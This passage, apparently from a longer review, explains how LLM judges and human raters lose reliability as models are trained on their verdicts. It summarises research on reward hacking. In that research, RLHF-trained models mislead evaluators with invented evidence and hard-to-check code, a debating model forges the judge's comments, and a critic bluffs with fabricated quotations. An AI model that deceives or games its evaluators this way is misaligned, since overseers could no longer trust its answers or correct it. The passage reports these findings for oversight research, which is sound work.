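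The researchers trained three models as judges, each with three methods. All nine judges trained on weak models' answers were less accurate on strong models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Training on strong models' answers instead made the judges 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate on those answers. These judges were at most 3.3 points less accurate on weak models' answers than the judges trained on weak models' answers.

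Harder material may explain some of the drop, because problems that a strong model sometimes gets wrong are likely to be difficult. But the gain from retraining shows that unfamiliarity also contributed. The judges were less accurate on new questions too.

Regularly retraining the judge is practical in mathematics, where an answer key supplies the verdicts. In a specialist field, somebody would have to determine which of the strong model's answers were right for each retraining, which is the work the judge was meant to save. The same difficulty arises within a single training run when a judge's verdicts serve as the reward, because the model's answers change as it learns.

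### When approval becomes the reward

Developers commonly train assistants by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate a model's responses, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the assistant learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The assistant can raise its reward by giving better answers or by *reward hacking*, which means exploiting mistakes in the scoring.

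Suppose a model answers half of its questions correctly and can't solve the rest. The judge accepts 90% of right answers, 70% of wrong answers backed by invented statistics, and 20% of other wrong answers. At first, 10% of the wrong answers contain invented statistics. Training raises that share to 90% because the judge accepts these answers more often than other wrong ones.

| | Before training | After training |
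|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 50% | 50% |
| Wrong answers that the judge accepts | 25% | 65% |
| All answers that the judge accepts | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| Youden's J | 0.65 | 0.25 |

The judge is as gullible as before about each kind of answer, but she has become a worse evaluator because she now sees more of the answers that fool her. Correcting for this with error rates measured before training doesn't help. With the old rates, the correction from the previous section would put the model's accuracy at (0.775 − 0.25) ÷ (0.90 − 0.25), or 81%, when it is still 50%.

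This process can occur without the model intending to deceive. It also makes some of the evaluator's mistakes more harmful than others. Elasky and colleagues point out that a false acceptance teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas a false rejection only withholds a reward from a good answer. This makes their finding that a critic reduces false acceptances more important.

### People who became worse judges

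Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect on human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a model answered two-option questions about a long passage and argued for its answers. Thirty-five freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had the passage and three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote programs, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to check each one and could run it on their own tests.

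For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general ratings of chatbots. For programming, they first watched people check programs and found that these evaluators relied on a few simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between one person's verdicts and another's.

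The table compares people's judgments of the model before and after this training.

| | Reading, specialised reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that people accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The model's answers were hardly more accurate after training. With the specialised reward, readers were wrong more than half the time. The last row compares figures for the same questions, all of which the model got wrong both before and after training. Lack of effort doesn't explain the change either, because readers used their full three minutes in both cases and the programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

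Training made generic checks less useful. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which any reader could notice. Afterwards, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and it made up more convincing evidence or picked misleading passages from the text. Its programs were harder to read and had fewer of the obvious mistakes that people look for first. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test that the evaluators had written but only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

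As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often, so the flawed reward seems to be the cause.

Wen and colleagues used models that were small by current standards, with about 7 billion parameters, and their evaluators had domain knowledge but lacked time. People with less expertise, whom they didn't test, would probably have been easier to mislead, since they couldn't have caught the errors even with more time.

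### Debate as the source of the reward

A model may learn to exploit what its judge overlooks, and a critic who points out the flaws might prevent this. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that training models to debate made judges more accurate on questions about texts, the first success of this kind. It did not test whether a judge's verdicts on debates could be used to train a model to solve problems.

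*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by a team at Google DeepMind, tested this in 2026 with competition-style mathematics problems. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an LLM judge supplies the reward. The model in training was similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The judge never changed. Each debate went as follows:

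1. The model, in the role of "Alice", writes a solution.
2. The same model, in the role of "Bob", writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads both and decides whether Alice's final answer is right. It does this eight times.
4. Alice's reward is the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob's is the remainder. If six of the eight favour Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

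For comparison, the researchers trained the model with the judge's verdicts but no critic and, separately, with an answer key. In the other two conditions, they used the answer key only to measure the results.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the reward kept rising |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
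| Answer key | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

By this measure, debate recovered 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key. (Burns and colleagues measured a different gap, from the teacher's accuracy to the ceiling.)

The researchers tracked the judge's quality with the Matthews correlation coefficient, the correlation between its verdicts and the truth. Like J, it is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. If *x* is the share of answers that are right and *y* the share the judge accepts, it equals

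J × √(*x*(1 − *x*) ÷ [*y*(1 − *y*)]).

In the invented example with false statistics, it would fall from 0.66 to 0.30. In the experiment, it declined steadily without a critic and held up much longer with one.

Without a critic, Alice learned to insert fake comments from the judge or from Bob into her solutions. About 90% of her answers did this by the time training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. Alice did not learn to fake comments when she was trained with a critic, although she still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

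The difference in peak accuracy is small, and stability matters more. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so she needs a method that still works if she trains for too long. But part of that stability may come from slower learning. The researchers used a learning rate a quarter as large for debate, and only half of the training examples went towards improving Alice's solutions, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the critic from the effect of slower learning.

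### Keeping the critic honest

The critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew long and he won almost every debate because the judge favored length. The researchers think debate training will usually lead to this unless developers restrict the players. A word limit prevents this but also keeps the critic from explaining a subtle error.

Instructions had little effect. In most runs, the prompt told Bob to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions. He often conceded early in training but rarely did later, because conceding earned him no reward. Some of his objections identified steps that Alice had skipped, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. Training also overrode an instruction to Alice to give wrong answers. She obeyed it at first but became nearly as accurate as she was without it, because solving problems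 correctly was the easier way to win.

The team also describes a concurrent experiment by other researchers, who used a Qwen model and easier mathematics problems. There, too, debate training made solutions more accurate, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. One key difference, the team notes, is that the Qwen model could already solve most of its problems before training. The team thinks this is why the other researchers limited the length of the model's reasoning. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained models on prover-estimator debate, which is meant to defeat obfuscated arguments. They report a mismatch between what the game rewarded and truthful reasoning, even though they had set the rewards to fit the theory's assumptions.

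Two simpler aids for the judge did worse than using the judge alone. When the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, accuracy fell sooner because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. When Alice had to write her solution as short numbered steps for the judge to check in turn, accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster, perhaps because the format interfered with her reasoning.

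Generic operations such as comparing two answers or checking one step at a time can help someone score a fixed set of answers. In these preliminary tests, they didn't keep the judge reliable when a model was trained on its verdicts.

### A deliberately weakened judge

To widen the gap between judge and model, the DeepMind team stopped the judge from reasoning before it answered and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. With these limits, the judge could hardly solve the problems itself. The researchers also tried letting Alice reply to Bob's critique.

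The weakened judge deteriorated fastest with no critic, more slowly with one, and slowest when Alice could reply. Alice's solutions were least accurate with no critic, more accurate with one, and most accurate when she could reply. Her accuracy with the reply was nearly as high as it had been with the ordinary judge and a single critique. The reply had made no difference with the ordinary judge, whose verdicts the critic already kept stable.

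With the reply, the weakened judge started from a lower level than the ordinary judge did with a single critique, but it lost quality at about the same rate. The researchers suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level. This is encouraging for weak evaluators, since a judge that is often wrong can still provide a useful reward if the model doesn't learn to make it wrong more often.

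The debates were less encouraging, because Bob relied mostly on bluffing against the weakened judge. He made up quotations, falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem, and used bold type and capital letters for emphasis. Alice's replies became equally aggressive. Her solutions still improved, probably because a correct solution remained somewhat easier to defend.

The team also tested how much a critic could help if it had no reason to mislead. They trained Bob with the answer key while Alice stayed fixed. He became reasonably good at classifying her solutions as right or wrong, but he improved only slowly when his reward depended on persuading the judge of the correct verdict. This suggests that a critic's knowledge is of little use if the judge can't recognize when the critic is right. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too erratic for Bob to learn from.

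All of these results come from mathematics, where each problem has one correct answer. In medicine or law, a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound objection from one that is only plausible.

### Scoring a student by its teacher's labels

A student model can do well without its teacher being a reliable evaluator. In the example at the start of this section, the student is right 72% of the time because it had relevant knowledge before it saw any labels. The teacher is still right only 60% of the time, so it would be a poor judge of the student's performance.

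Suppose the teacher scores the student by comparing their answers to two-option questions. If the two make their mistakes independently, they will agree on

0.72 × 0.60 + 0.28 × 0.40 = 54.4%

of questions. A perfect student would agree with the teacher on 60%, and a student that copied every mistake would agree on 100%. The teacher's scores would therefore rank the copy first, although it is the least accurate of the three.

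Burns and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem in choosing when to stop training. On the language questions, stopping when the student best matched the teacher's labels recovered about 10 percentage points less of the gap than stopping when the student was most accurate. They could measure this difference only because they had the correct labels.

Without any correct labels, a developer can't be sure that a student has improved on its teacher. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the teachers' labels, and everything else a developer could observe, are identical. In one, the student's mean squared error is 3 lower than its teacher's, and in the other it is 1 higher. The developer can't find out which situation they are in by collecting more unlabelled examples.

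A small number of expert labels can be enough to choose between teachers. In Li and Cai's setting, choosing between *m* teachers depends on at most *m* − 1 unknown quantities, however large the student is, so specialists would have to label only enough examples to estimate those quantities rather than the whole training set.
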